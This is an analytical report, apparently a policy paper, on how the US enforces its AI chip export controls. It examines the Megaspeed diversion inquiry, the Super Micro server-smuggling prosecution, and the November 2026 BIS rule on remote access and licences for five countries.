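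But these cases show only that BIS attached reporting conditions to sales, and it might have approved the sales without them. BIS approved large sales of the H200 to China without a general duty to report after delivery, so verification evidently did not decide the matter. Singapore had prosecuted suspected fraudsters and accepted a BIS check, yet it still became one of the five countries that need licences. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, has since praised its cooperation and said that trustworthy companies will keep their access, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore can shape standard for trusted AI data centres* (2026). Singapore's companies will have reason to believe that assurance once BIS starts granting them licences quickly.

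Better evidence may come in 2027, because Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence requirement applies to neoclouds abroad but not to every foreign customer. The market-loss argument would gain support if neoclouds in countries that the November rule did not single out began to order fewer Nvidia chips than similar buyers without the requirement. Outsiders could also test the other argument if BIS published its approval rates for applicants with and without location checks.

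### Ways to share control

The simplest option is for the host country to inspect. In 2026 Indonesian officials raided the office of a Megaspeed subsidiary after a request from the FBI, and found server racks without the AI chips that should have been in them. Local police can enter a building by force, which BIS officers cannot. But the host chooses what to investigate and what to pass on. A government that has spent years attracting data centres may not want to find out that one of them is a front. Thailand's vice minister for commerce, however, told CNBC that the country would look more closely at data centres because it does not want to be a smuggling hub.

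Governments can settle such things in advance by agreement. During President Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced plans for a very large AI campus in Abu Dhabi, and the Emirates promised to bring their security rules closer to American ones and to help prevent diversion. A deal like this suits a country with a few enormous sites and a government with influence over the buyers. It would be harder to copy in Singapore or Malaysia, where chips pass through many private resellers. The Emirates also bargained with money and energy that most countries do not have, so smaller buyers may fear that they will be monitored but still not get the chips.

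A joint registry would require less of each government, because each would contribute records it already controls. If Nvidia's records showed 10,000 chips sold for use in Malaysia, but Malaysian customs had serial numbers for only 7,000 that arrived, someone should look for the other 3,000. A neutral body could compare the two lists and report only the mismatches, so that BIS would not get Malaysia's customs files and Malaysia would not get Nvidia's sales records. Singapore could add the invoices that connect the two sets of records. Customs forms would have to include serial numbers, and the governments would have to agree on who follows up a mismatch.

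Other countries could best address the sovereignty objection by adopting the same controls themselves. Singapore refuses to enforce unilateral controls, but it does enforce those that many countries have agreed on, such as controls on goods for making weapons. If it put advanced AI chips on its own control list, moving them to a forbidden buyer would be a crime in Singapore, and its police would not need to look for false statements in the paperwork. Controls in Taiwan would be even more useful, since it could record the chips before they entered the resale market. In June 2025, Taiwan began requiring permits for exports to Huawei and SMIC, China's largest chip foundry.

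Chatham House supports shared rules because smugglers look for the gaps between national ones. Agreeing on shared rules would be slow in the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 countries coordinate controls on military and dual-use goods, because it decides by consensus and Russia is a member. A smaller group could move faster, but its members would want a say in when the rules changed. The US allowed H200 sales to China in January 2026 and required licences for Singapore in November. A government that had written the January policy into its own law would have had to explain the November one to its companies.

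## Megaspeed and the server-smuggling prosecutions: what the records showed and missed

American and Singaporean investigators both suspected Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, of diverting Nvidia chips, and each side lacked records that the other could have supplied. No criminal charges against the company were public by December 1, 2026. Its case tests what officials do once records look suspicious. In a separate American case, a contractor has pleaded guilty to helping send servers to China. Prosecutors in that case say that smugglers used replicas to deceive inspectors, which makes it a test of whether inspections can find missing chips at all.

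### What researchers found in public records

Much of what the public knows about Megaspeed's size comes from trade records. C4ADS (2026), the research group that published Kondi's report, puts the company's imports of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025 at $4.6 billion. Bloomberg and The New York Times have reported that Megaspeed was Southeast Asia's largest importer of that hardware.

C4ADS used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate records to identify three routes by which restricted chips probably reach Chinese users. The government records, which cover July 2025 to January 2026, show that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million, or roughly $30,000 each. The chips were part of contracts worth millions of dollars and came through companies without the usual credentials. Most of the buyers had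 ties to the Chinese government and defence industry.

In the trade data, C4ADS found 50 shipments of restricted chips that went through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, an average of about $268,000 each, which is roughly the price of a single AI server.

The third route is opaque ownership, as in Megaspeed's case. C4ADS describes a web of ultimate beneficial owners (the people who control a company at the end of a chain of shareholdings) who "may have ties" to China.

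The evidence is stronger for some of these routes than for others. A Chinese university's purchase record that names a restricted chip is fairly direct evidence that one was on sale in China. The $4.6 billion is the value of Megaspeed's imports, which may have been entirely lawful, and is not an estimate of smuggling.

C4ADS thinks its findings almost certainly understate the problem, because it counted only chips named in the documents. The server case suggests the gap is large, since prosecutors put the value of that case at about $2.5 billion, nearly 190 times the value of all 50 shipments. Public records can therefore produce good leads, but they are a poor way to measure how many chips reach China.

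### Megaspeed: who had which records

BIS had no licence files for most of Megaspeed's purchases, because chips for Malaysia generally did not need a licence before November 2026. But the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) say in a joint statement that Commerce opened its investigation of the company in 2024, after its monitoring for chip diversion detected suspicious activity.

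| Date | What happened | Who held the most useful records |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 to 2025 | Megaspeed imports $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware | Customs agencies, Nvidia and the server makers |
| 2024 | Commerce opens an investigation | Commerce |
| February 2025 | Singapore's police and customs start their own, into possible false declarations | Singapore, for the declarations; Malaysia and the server makers, for the proof |
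| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed | Nvidia |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list; BIS makes an end-use check | Megaspeed |
| July 2025 onwards | Singapore asks the United States for help in getting records from Super Micro | Super Micro |
| November 2026 | BIS puts Megaspeed on the Entity List | Commerce and Justice |

Commerce took between four and seventeen months to ask Nvidia for its sales records, although Nvidia is an American company that BIS can subpoena. Investigators may have waited to avoid alerting a suspect, as they sometimes do. But Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed within about two months of the request, so an earlier request might have ended the sales sooner.

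Records that could show who owned Megaspeed are harder to get. Since late 2023, a seller has needed a licence to supply these chips to a company that is headquartered in China, or whose ultimate parent is, even if the chips are going to Malaysia. If Megaspeed's ultimate parent was Chinese, some of its purchases could have been illegal even if every chip stayed in Malaysia. According to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), BIS lists "7Road International" as another name for the company's Singapore and Thai businesses, and 7Road is also the name of a Chinese games company. The shared name is a reason to look further, but it does not show who owned Megaspeed when it bought the chips.

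Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with all applicable laws, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). It has also opened an internal investigation and says verifiable evidence does not support the press reports about it.

### What the inspections could establish

BIS officers visited Megaspeed on June 24, 2025, and interviewed Alice Huang, its chief executive at the time. The joint statement mentions the visit but not what the officers found.

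Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs says that the servers passed through Singapore on their way to Malaysia and never entered the Singapore market. So if the officers visited only the company's Singapore office, they could have read its papers and questioned its chief executive, but they would have seen few servers.

Even in the right building, they would have had a great deal to count. If each chip cost $35,000, including its share of the server, $4.6 billion would have bought about 130,000 of them. The real number depends on the models and on how much of the money went on networking equipment. But a server with eight H200s uses about 10 kilowatts at full load, so 130,000 such chips would need

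130,000 ÷ 8 × 10 kW ≈ 160 megawatts,

before any cooling. No data centre can hide or invent that much electricity. Utility bills would have been a cheap first test of whether Megaspeed was running anything like the number of chips it had imported. They would not show whose chips were using the power, and BIS would have needed Malaysia's help to get them.

Nvidia said in late 2025 that its staff had also visited Megaspeed's sites and found no evidence of diversion. This is weak evidence in Megaspeed's favour, since Nvidia was checking its own customer and has not published a count of chips by serial number. In the 2026 raid in Indonesia, officials found racks at a Megaspeed subsidiary without the expected chips. This suggests diversion, but it does not show where the chips went or whether anyone had ever installed them.

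Singapore's police interviewed Alice Huang on the day of the BIS visit and took her passport because she did not live in Singapore. They wanted to know whether the servers had gone on from Malaysia, contrary to the declarations made in Singapore. In February 2026 they decided that they could not prove an offence over those declarations, but concluded that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role in the company. They gave her a stern warning, returned her passport and barred her from coming back, and she left the same day.

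That decision was reasonable on the evidence Singapore had, but it let the person who probably knew most about the servers leave while two investigations into the company were still open. *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case* (Garekar, 2026) reports that the two governments discussed the case at a senior level in Washington in mid-November, 16 months after Singapore first asked for help with Super Micro's records.

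### Whether Commerce held back its own investigation

Both departments agree that the Justice Department took the lead in a criminal investigation after the June 2025 check. The dispute is about why Commerce stepped back, and most of the evidence comes from unnamed officials.

Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) summarises New York Times reporting on the case. In August 2025 Nvidia's general counsel allegedly emailed BIS officials about the case and said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had given permission. The officials declined a meeting and forwarded the emails. Hours later Kessler told them to handle the case "strictly by the book". Later that year, according to the same reporting, Commerce paused its work at the Justice Department's request.

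*Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) links the emails and the pause more closely than this sequence supports. Regulators often pause for prosecutors, because a second set of interviews can damage a criminal case. If the account is accurate, the staff refused the meeting and Kessler's written instruction was correct. But it would be odd for the head of an enforcement agency to invite the supplier's lawyer to contact investigators.

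A broader and more serious allegation is that Commerce officials impeded investigations into chip smuggling. In CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026), a source says that cases "died inside Commerce" and that investigators turned to the FBI instead. According to Repocharts' summary of the CBS report, *Lutnick Reportedly Blocked Nvidia Chip Smuggling Probes at Commerce* (2026), one source said officials cut back 50 or 60 investigations involving Nvidia chips after meetings with Jensen Huang and the company's general counsel. A spokesperson for the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, called the claims "completely false".

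Much of this should be checkable, because fifty closed investigations would leave case files with dates and the names of whoever closed them. Two senior House Democrats asked Lutnick to provide records by December 1 on whether Nvidia had contacted investigators and whether Commerce had halted the inquiry, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Lutnick has said he will testify to the Senate Banking Committee on December 17, and the committee has authorised a subpoena in case he doesn't.

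In their defence, the two departments point to 17 people charged in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. Those cases show that the government prosecutes smugglers, but they don't show how it treated Megaspeed or other large Nvidia customers.

### Seventeen months to the Entity List

BIS filed the rule adding Megaspeed to the Entity List on November 23, 2026, 17 months after its officers visited the company. The rule covers seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. BIS will review applications for licences to supply them under a presumption of denial.

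BIS listed the seven because of a "significant risk" that they were involved in diversion or would be, without finding that any of them had diverted chips. This standard is much lower than the one a prosecutor has to meet, and it exists so that BIS can act before it can prove a crime. BIS had been investigating since 2024, and by June 2025 it had asked for Nvidia's records and interviewed the chief executive. Unless it learned something important later, it could probably have justified the listing in the second half of 2025.

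Two decent arguments support waiting to list Megaspeed. The Justice Department may have asked for quiet while it gathered evidence, and Nvidia had already stopped its own sales. But a company's "no sell" list binds only that company, so server makers and resellers that already had Nvidia chips could lawfully have kept supplying Megaspeed. An Entity List entry applies to all of them. Publicity also seems to have sped up the listing, which came about two weeks after newspapers began reporting on how Commerce had handled the case.

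Another of the seven companies, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, according to CNBC's account of a Reuters report. Alibaba says Apex never diverted restricted chips and that it will use all legal avenues to protect its rights. The restrictions on Apex don't cover Alibaba itself, which BIS had earlier cleared to buy 75,000 chips for use in China. There may be a good reason to treat the two differently, because the risks at a Singapore subsidiary can differ from those in a licensed sale, but outsiders can't easily see a consistent judgement about Alibaba in the two decisions.

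### What Jensen Huang told the Senate

The Senate Banking Committee questioned Jensen Huang, the only witness, for nearly four hours on December 3, 2026, at a hearing called *Protecting America's AI Advantage*. He said, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He also said he had "great confidence" that Nvidia's own customers did not send chips to China, according to CBS News.

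Both statements can be true if the smuggling starts with someone who buys from Nvidia's customers. But to be so confident, Nvidia would need good information about those later sales, which few of its customers have to provide.

Huang's written statement is carefully limited to what he and Nvidia believed. He says he believes Nvidia never supplied restricted chips to a buyer that it thought was sending them on to China or would do so, and that he did not think Megaspeed was doing this. A company could honestly say this without having looked very hard. The EAR's definition of knowledge also includes awareness of a high probability, so Nvidia's belief would not settle whether it had broken a rule. No public record shows that Nvidia knew of any diversion by Megaspeed.

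Huang also had a conflict of interest. He testified that he had a relationship with Alice Huang from late 2024 until late 2025 or early 2026, a period that included Commerce's request for records, Nvidia's decision to stop selling to Megaspeed and at least some of Nvidia's inspections. He says he never gave her confidential information. Nvidia did cut off her company during the relationship, which is some evidence that the relationship did not determine Nvidia's decision. Even so, a seller's inspection is weaker evidence when the seller's chief executive has an undisclosed tie to the customer, and BIS would have needed to know about the tie to judge how far to trust the inspections.

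Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Huang whether anyone in the federal government had questioned him about chip smuggling. "Not that I recall," he answered. He added that, to his knowledge, law enforcement had not asked him to preserve or hand over records. His answers are consistent with the joint statement, since Commerce had asked his company for records, not Huang himself. But the Justice Department had been leading a criminal investigation for a year or more. Prosecutors probably had questions for the head of the company whose chips were at issue, though they may not have reached him yet.

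Nvidia has since created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and its board has a new committee to oversee national security and export controls. These changes may help with conflicts of interest inside the company, but they do not give BIS any new records.

### What was missing in the Megaspeed case

BIS had the legal power to take the main steps. It spotted the company and got permission for a visit. It could also obtain Nvidia's records, and it could have used the Entity List much earlier. Its staff shortage may explain some of the delay, though a $4.6 billion importer should have been among its top priorities.

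If the chips had signed location checks, investigators would have known in 2025 how many were running in Malaysia, instead of trying to work out the number from declarations and visits. But BIS could have listed the company without that number, because it needed to show only a risk.

The clearest failure was that officials did not act on facts they already had. Commerce has not released the documents that would show whether they lacked the will or were properly waiting for prosecutors. Singapore, by contrast, had suspects and a legal theory but could not get the foreign records it needed to test its case.

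This conclusion would change if the chips stayed in the data centres and Chinese companies used them remotely. The Bureau of Industry and Security had no rule aimed at such rentals until its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect in November, so the missing element would have been a legal power.

### The $2.5 billion server case

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three people associated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of American AI technology to China. They included Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the company, and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor. According to the indictment, as summarised in China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026), the scheme began around October 2023, almost two and a half years before the charges.

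Prosecutors allege that the servers contained H200 and B200 chips and went from the United States to a shell company in Southeast Asia, which sent them on to China. This case is unusual because the servers left from the United States, so they should have had American export declarations listing a buyer, a value and a destination. The manufacturer had the orders, the serial numbers and the buyer's statements about where the servers would be used. On paper, the government and the seller had almost everything that BIS lacked in the Megaspeed case.

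Many of those records were allegedly false. The defendants are accused of faking documents and using dummy equipment to pass audits (Kozlowskyj, 2026, *AI Chip Smuggling*). Surveillance footage reportedly shows Sun and another person loosening serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and putting them on dummy servers (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*).

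Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026, to four counts covering export violations, smuggling, defrauding the United States and obstruction of justice. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that a court filing the next day made the plea public. Liaw denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). His trial was due in November, but Patel reports that the court moved it to March 2027 after his lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena that might matter to the defence.

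Sun's plea establishes his own part in a conspiracy to send servers to China. It proves nothing against Liaw, and $2.5 billion remains the prosecutors' figure. Patel expects that pleas like this one will usually produce cooperating witnesses, so the trial may reveal much more about who organised the inspections and who knew the servers were fakes.

### Why the replicas could work

Suppose a warehouse should contain 600 servers, but smugglers have replaced 180 of them, or 30 percent, with empty cases that carry the original serial-number stickers. An auditor checks 50 at random against a list of serial numbers, and all 50 match. Checking all 600 serial numbers would not reveal the smuggling either, because the stickers on the empty cases are real.

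Now suppose that the auditor picks ten servers at random and switches them on. The chance that all ten are real is about

0.7^10 ≈ 0.028,

or less than 3 percent. Ten working tests would be far more useful than 600 readings of a sticker. If the smugglers had replaced every server, one test would be enough.

Switching a server on is still not a perfect test, because a smuggler could put cheap chips in the case and make them report the right model. Requiring the chips to sign a challenge, as in a ping check, would expose the substitutes.

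Who carries out the test also matters. Prosecutors say that people associated with the server maker took part in the scheme. If so, even a careful company audit could have failed, because the people the auditors were trying to catch could have known what they would check and when. This is a strong argument against letting sellers certify their own deliveries, and it also applies to the Chip Security Act's option of relying on company statements.

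Many smugglers use simpler methods. Within a week of the Super Micro arrests, the authorities arrested three other people over an order of 750 servers worth about $170 million. According to Kozlowskyj, they are mainly accused of signing false certifications that the equipment was not for China. Such certifications do little to stop someone determined to lie, but they give prosecutors a false statement to use afterwards.

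### What was missing in the server case

Enforcement lacked a technical check that a replica could not pass, done by someone independent of the seller. BIS already had authority over an American manufacturer exporting from the United States, and the prosecution shows that the government was willing to act once it had evidence. More inspectors would have helped only if they did more than compare stickers with a list.

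An inspector could have done such a test in an afternoon by switching on ten servers. At roughly $227,000 per server, the price in the $170 million case, $2.5 billion would buy about 11,000 of them.

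## The November 2026 rule: controls revised after diversion

Switching on ten servers would reveal nothing wrong at a data centre that rents genuine servers to a Chinese company. Such rentals were also generally lawful until November 19, 2026, when BIS published an interim final rule that took effect the same day and closed part of this gap. It also requires licences for AI chips going to five more countries and formally ends the AI Diffusion Rule. Following an executive order, the new rule uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", with the same meaning.

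### Why renting out a chip was not an export

In January 2009 BIS advised that providing computing power through a grid or cloud was not subject to the EAR. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. A customer who rents a chip sends in data and gets results back, while the chip stays where it is. Similarly, BIS said that letting a foreigner use a program on an American server was not an export if the user could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

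This made sense while the rented machines were ordinary servers that a Chinese company could also buy. From October 2022, Chinese companies could not freely buy the best AI chips, but the 2009 opinion still let them rent the same chips in Malaysia.

The new rule narrows the old position without abandoning it. It regulates the supply of chips to data centres, and whether a licence is needed depends on the data centre's customers. BIS has not declared that renting out computing power is an export, so it avoids a dispute over whether ECRA lets it regulate a service. But the rule works best before the chips arrive, when the seller can still refuse to deliver them, and at that point the seller may know very little about who will rent them.

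### Which sales need a licence

Under the new section 744.24 of the EAR, a seller needs a licence if it knows that the chips are for a data centre that will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to companies whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in Macau or a D:5 country. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller takes a risk by not asking. The Bureau of Industry and Security expects chip exporters, foundries and data centres to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners.

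The requirement covers 3A090 chips, the computers containing them, and related software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory sold separately. According to Morrison Foerster, the usual minimum-content exemptions do not apply, so the requirement still covers chips built into a foreign server with little other American content.

This requirement overlaps with the one for the five countries and with an older one for Chinese-owned buyers. The table shows how all three would apply to a sale of 1,000 H200s.

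| Data centre buying the chips | H200s rented to Chinese companies | Does the seller need a licence? |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese-owned, in Japan | 500 | No |
| Japanese-owned, in Japan | 800 | Yes, because of the customers |
| Chinese-owned, in Japan | Any number | Yes, because of the owner |
| Malaysian-owned, in Malaysia | None | Yes, because of the country |
| American-owned, in Malaysia | None | No, if the required reports are filed |
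| American-owned, in Malaysia | 800 | Yes, because of the customers |

BIS will review applications under the new customer requirement case by case, but the Chinese-owned data centre in Japan would face a presumption of denial, which the January 2026 rule in the Federal Register (2026) kept for such buyers. A Chinese company that BIS would probably not allow to own 800 H200s in Japan might therefore be able to rent them there from an independent operator. There is a reasonable argument for treating the two cases differently, since the operator can cut off a tenant and BIS can require the operator to report on the tenant. The argument depends on BIS putting such conditions in the licence.

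The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos that an online shop or social media company shows its users. BIS says these do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption will be hard to police because the same chips can also train language models, and several large Chinese internet companies do both kinds of work. An operator would have to trust its tenant or inspect what the tenant was running, which is the most intrusive kind of monitoring.

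The new requirement covers only chips going to overseas data centres, so a Chinese company could still rent chips in a Virginia data centre without anyone needing a licence under section 744.24.

### How much computing power the threshold allows

The H100 and H200 have the same TPP, so the threshold is the same number of either chip:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips.

A data centre could provide up to 757 of them to Chinese companies without reaching the threshold. For Nvidia's newer B200, rated at about 36,000 TPP, the limit is 333 chips.

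The Bureau of Industry and Security says the rule restricts computing power at a level that can be used to train or run advanced AI models. Whether 757 H200s is such a level depends on the model. If they ran at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, they would perform

757 × 989.5 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 2.6 × 10^22 operations a day.

At that rate, a model needing 10^26 operations would take more than ten years to train. But DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its 2024 model V3 in only about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which are H100s with slower links between chips. The same training would take about five months on 757 H100s. The threshold therefore rules out the largest training runs but still allows some quite capable models. A customer would also have plenty of computing power to run a model it had trained elsewhere.

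The threshold is also weak because TPP measures speed, not total work. A customer who rents 1,000 H200s for a week exceeds the limit with 168,000 chip-hours, while one who rents 700 for a year stays under it with about 6.1 million. A limit on chip-hours would come closer to measuring what a customer can train, and cloud companies already meter usage for billing. It would be less useful against a customer who needs a lot of computing power for a few days, so BIS might want both limits.

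BIS anticipated that an operator might spread a customer over several buildings, so the total covers "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Two linked sites that each provide 400 H200s to Chinese companies would together exceed the threshold. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider whether to separate the computing power that serves Chinese companies from the rest.

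An operator could follow that advice and still serve a large Chinese customer by giving it 700 chips at each of two unconnected sites. The customer could also rent 700 chips from each of three unrelated companies. Splitting one training run this way is slow and awkward because the chips have to exchange data constantly. Answering users' questions with a finished model is easy to split because each question can go to a different site. The definition should therefore work better against training than against everyday use of a model.

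### Customers who arrive after the chips

A data centre might have no Chinese customers when it buys its chips, then sign one up a year later. The seller would have done nothing wrong, because its duty depends on what it knew at the time of the sale.

BIS treats this change of use as an in-country transfer, even if no servers move. If a data centre in Johor, for example, starts providing more than the threshold to Chinese companies, its owner or operator, or another party making the transfer, needs a licence. This applies even if that party took no part in the original sale.

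This is probably the most legally risky part of the rule. An operator could object that it used the chips to run a cloud business before and still does. BIS would answer that section 744.24 defines the use by who gets the computing power. That answer is plausible, but it comes close to regulating the rental itself, which BIS's earlier opinions put outside the EAR. The defence bill negotiated in December 2026 would make Commerce require licences for remote access, which should give this part a firmer legal basis if the bill becomes law.

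Data centres that provided this much computing power to Chinese companies before the rule came out have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after its effective date, to get a licence. Otherwise they must stop or "face future export restrictions". BIS has the most power over foreign data centres through their supply of future chips, and it threatens that supply instead of a fine for using the chips they already have.

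The deadline is also tight. BIS took an average of 62 days to process a licence application in 2025, so a data centre that wanted an answer by February 17 would have needed to apply by about December 17. Before applying, it would have to trace each large customer's ultimate parent. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's assertions about the legal status of earlier arrangements "contestable", and an operator may hesitate to describe its past rentals to BIS if BIS might treat them as violations. BIS would probably get more applications and better records if it clearly promised not to penalise rentals that were lawful when they began.

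### Chinese subsidiaries and the end of the AI Diffusion Rule

BIS had already tried in May 2026 to close a related gap concerning the November 2023 licence requirement for Chinese-owned buyers outside China.

The AI Diffusion Rule made this requirement harder to follow. It introduced three tiers of countries, described in Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026), and a worldwide licence requirement. Under the worldwide requirement, a buyer's having a Chinese parent company mattered less to whether a licence was needed.

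On May 13, 2025, two days before the compliance deadline, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. Some exporters could then argue that BIS had also stopped enforcing the requirement for Chinese subsidiaries.

BIS rejected that reading in guidance issued on May 31, 2026. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, BIS said the 2023 requirement remained fully in force despite its announcement about the Diffusion Rule. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) also treats the guidance as a clarification of the old rule.

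NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* describes the same events as an opening that Commerce created and left in place for a year. Nobody outside the government knows how many chips went to Chinese subsidiaries in that time. The guidance did not require data centres to stop using chips they already had, or anyone to stop servicing them.

Whether past sales were legal depends on which description is right. If the requirement never lapsed, sellers who supplied Chinese subsidiaries without a licence broke the law, and BIS should be asking them for records. If the May 2025 announcement suspended the requirement, those sales may have been lawful, and guidance issued a year later could not change that. A company accused of a violation would point to the announcement. BIS could have avoided this dispute in May 2025 with one sentence stating which older requirements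 still applied.

Morrison Foerster reports that the November rule removes the Diffusion Rule's control on model weights and several of its licence exceptions, and restores the earlier licence requirements for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. BIS kept the worldwide reach of the foreign-direct-product rule for advanced computing. Without that reach, a company could have argued that an H200 shipped from Taiwan to Singapore was outside American jurisdiction, and the new licence requirement for Singapore would not have covered many of the chips it was meant for.

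### Licences for five more countries

Sellers now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within one of those countries. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser.

For the H200 server in the earlier example, this is a larger change than the rule on renting. Its sale to the Singapore distributor, its resale there and its move to Malaysia would all now need a licence, unless the exclusion for American companies applied. The distributor needs permission before it sells to the reseller, so BIS learns the reseller's name before the reseller receives the server. If the reseller is a shell company set up a month earlier, BIS can refuse the sale or insist on an inspection.

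A distributor that is part of the scheme can lie or choose not to apply. Smugglers can also set up in a country not on the list. BIS can add that country more quickly than before, but only after someone notices the new route.

BIS has also reduced the ways that chip designers in places where AI chips need a licence can overcome the presumption that an advanced chip leaving a foundry is controlled. The change is aimed at companies that cannot buy Nvidia chips and instead have a foundry in a third country make their own. It may also burden honest designers in Singapore or Malaysia whose chips are unrelated to AI.

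The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also warns that Commerce will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system. This threat gives governments a reason to act against smugglers, but it could also discourage them from publishing what they find if officials fear that Washington will treat a successful investigation as proof of a national problem. BIS could reduce that fear by saying it will count investigations and shared records in a country's favour.

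### Reports on sales to American companies

The licence requirement for the five countries does not apply when the chips are for a company that is headquartered in the United States or whose ultimate parent is. An American cloud company can therefore keep sending chips to its data centre in Johor without a licence, provided that BIS gets reports.

*US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) says the exempt companies file these reports monthly. Morrison Foerster says whoever exports, reexports or transfers the chips must file them. A cloud company that ships its own servers is both the exempt company and the exporter. But if a server maker in Taiwan sells to the cloud company's Malaysian subsidiary, the server maker should file the reports.

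Monthly reports are a considerable improvement on the trusted data centre programme of 2024, which required them only twice a year. Combined with the licence files for everyone else, they should give BIS its first regular picture of lawful sales into these five countries. BIS would know, for example, roughly how many chips had gone to American companies in Malaysia in a given month, and could ask why one company's purchases had suddenly tripled.

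But a seller knows what it delivered and to whom, and usually doesn't know what happens to the chips afterwards. If the American company moves them to another building, or closes the site and sells them, the original seller may never find out. Someone would have to apply for a separate licence or file a separate report for the later sale. The reports would be much more useful if they included serial numbers and the address of each site.

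The reports also do not replace checks on the customers. An American parent company makes smuggling less likely, but the parent may be willing to rent the chips to a Chinese company. If the rented computing power exceeds the threshold, the supplier needs a licence under section 744.24, whoever owns the building. BIS would not learn of such a rental from a report on the sale of the chips alone.

### What BIS disclosed about its evidence

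The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defends the rule on renting mainly on grounds of consistency. A Chinese-owned data centre in Malaysia already needed a licence for its chips, so it made little sense to let its owner rent unlimited numbers of chips from a neighbouring data centre. BIS calls the new requirement "a logical extension of existing controls". The argument is fairly strong, and it does not depend on proof of smuggling.

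BIS was also unlikely to have much proof, because compliance records are most useful for finding violations, and a company that rented chips lawfully had not committed one. Congressman John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, said China had been exploiting such loopholes "for years" (Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026)). If so, most of the evidence would be in the data centres' rental contracts, which BIS had no routine way to see.

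But consistency does not show how large the problem is, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) reports that BIS did not quantify the remote computing it was worried about. Without an estimate, nobody outside the government can judge whether a threshold of 12,000,000 TPP would catch most of the computing power that Chinese companies rent or only the few biggest contracts. Operators also cannot easily predict how many of them will need licences.

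The country list needs evidence more than the rule on renting does, because it rests on BIS's factual claim that the five countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objects that the rule gives no country-by-country account of the evidence. The rule also does not establish how much of the problem new licences would solve, compared with better enforcement of the old requirements.

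Public evidence supports including the four Southeast Asian countries on the list. Megaspeed had a business or subsidiary in Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, and its servers went to Malaysia. The rule does not name the company. BIS may have listed these countries because of what it learned from the investigation, or because most of the region's chip trade goes through the same few places.

Brazil's inclusion is much harder to explain from the public record. The shipments that C4ADS traced to Hong Kong and mainland China went through Vietnam, Malaysia or India, which is not among the five countries. None went through Brazil. Intelligence reports may show something about Brazil that trade data do not, and BIS could not publish those. But it could publish how many end-use checks it had made in each country, and how many had unfavorable results, without exposing a source or a suspect. If those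 figures did not support the list, officials would have had reason to review it.

It is also unclear how much BIS staff, who hold the compliance records, contributed to the rule. BIS says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which coordinates national security policy for the President, wrote the rule and ordered BIS to issue it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." BIS staff may still have supplied data or corrected drafts. But it would be strange to leave them out of writing the rule, since they have to enforce it and would know better than anyone which licence conditions companies evade and which buyers give false addresses.

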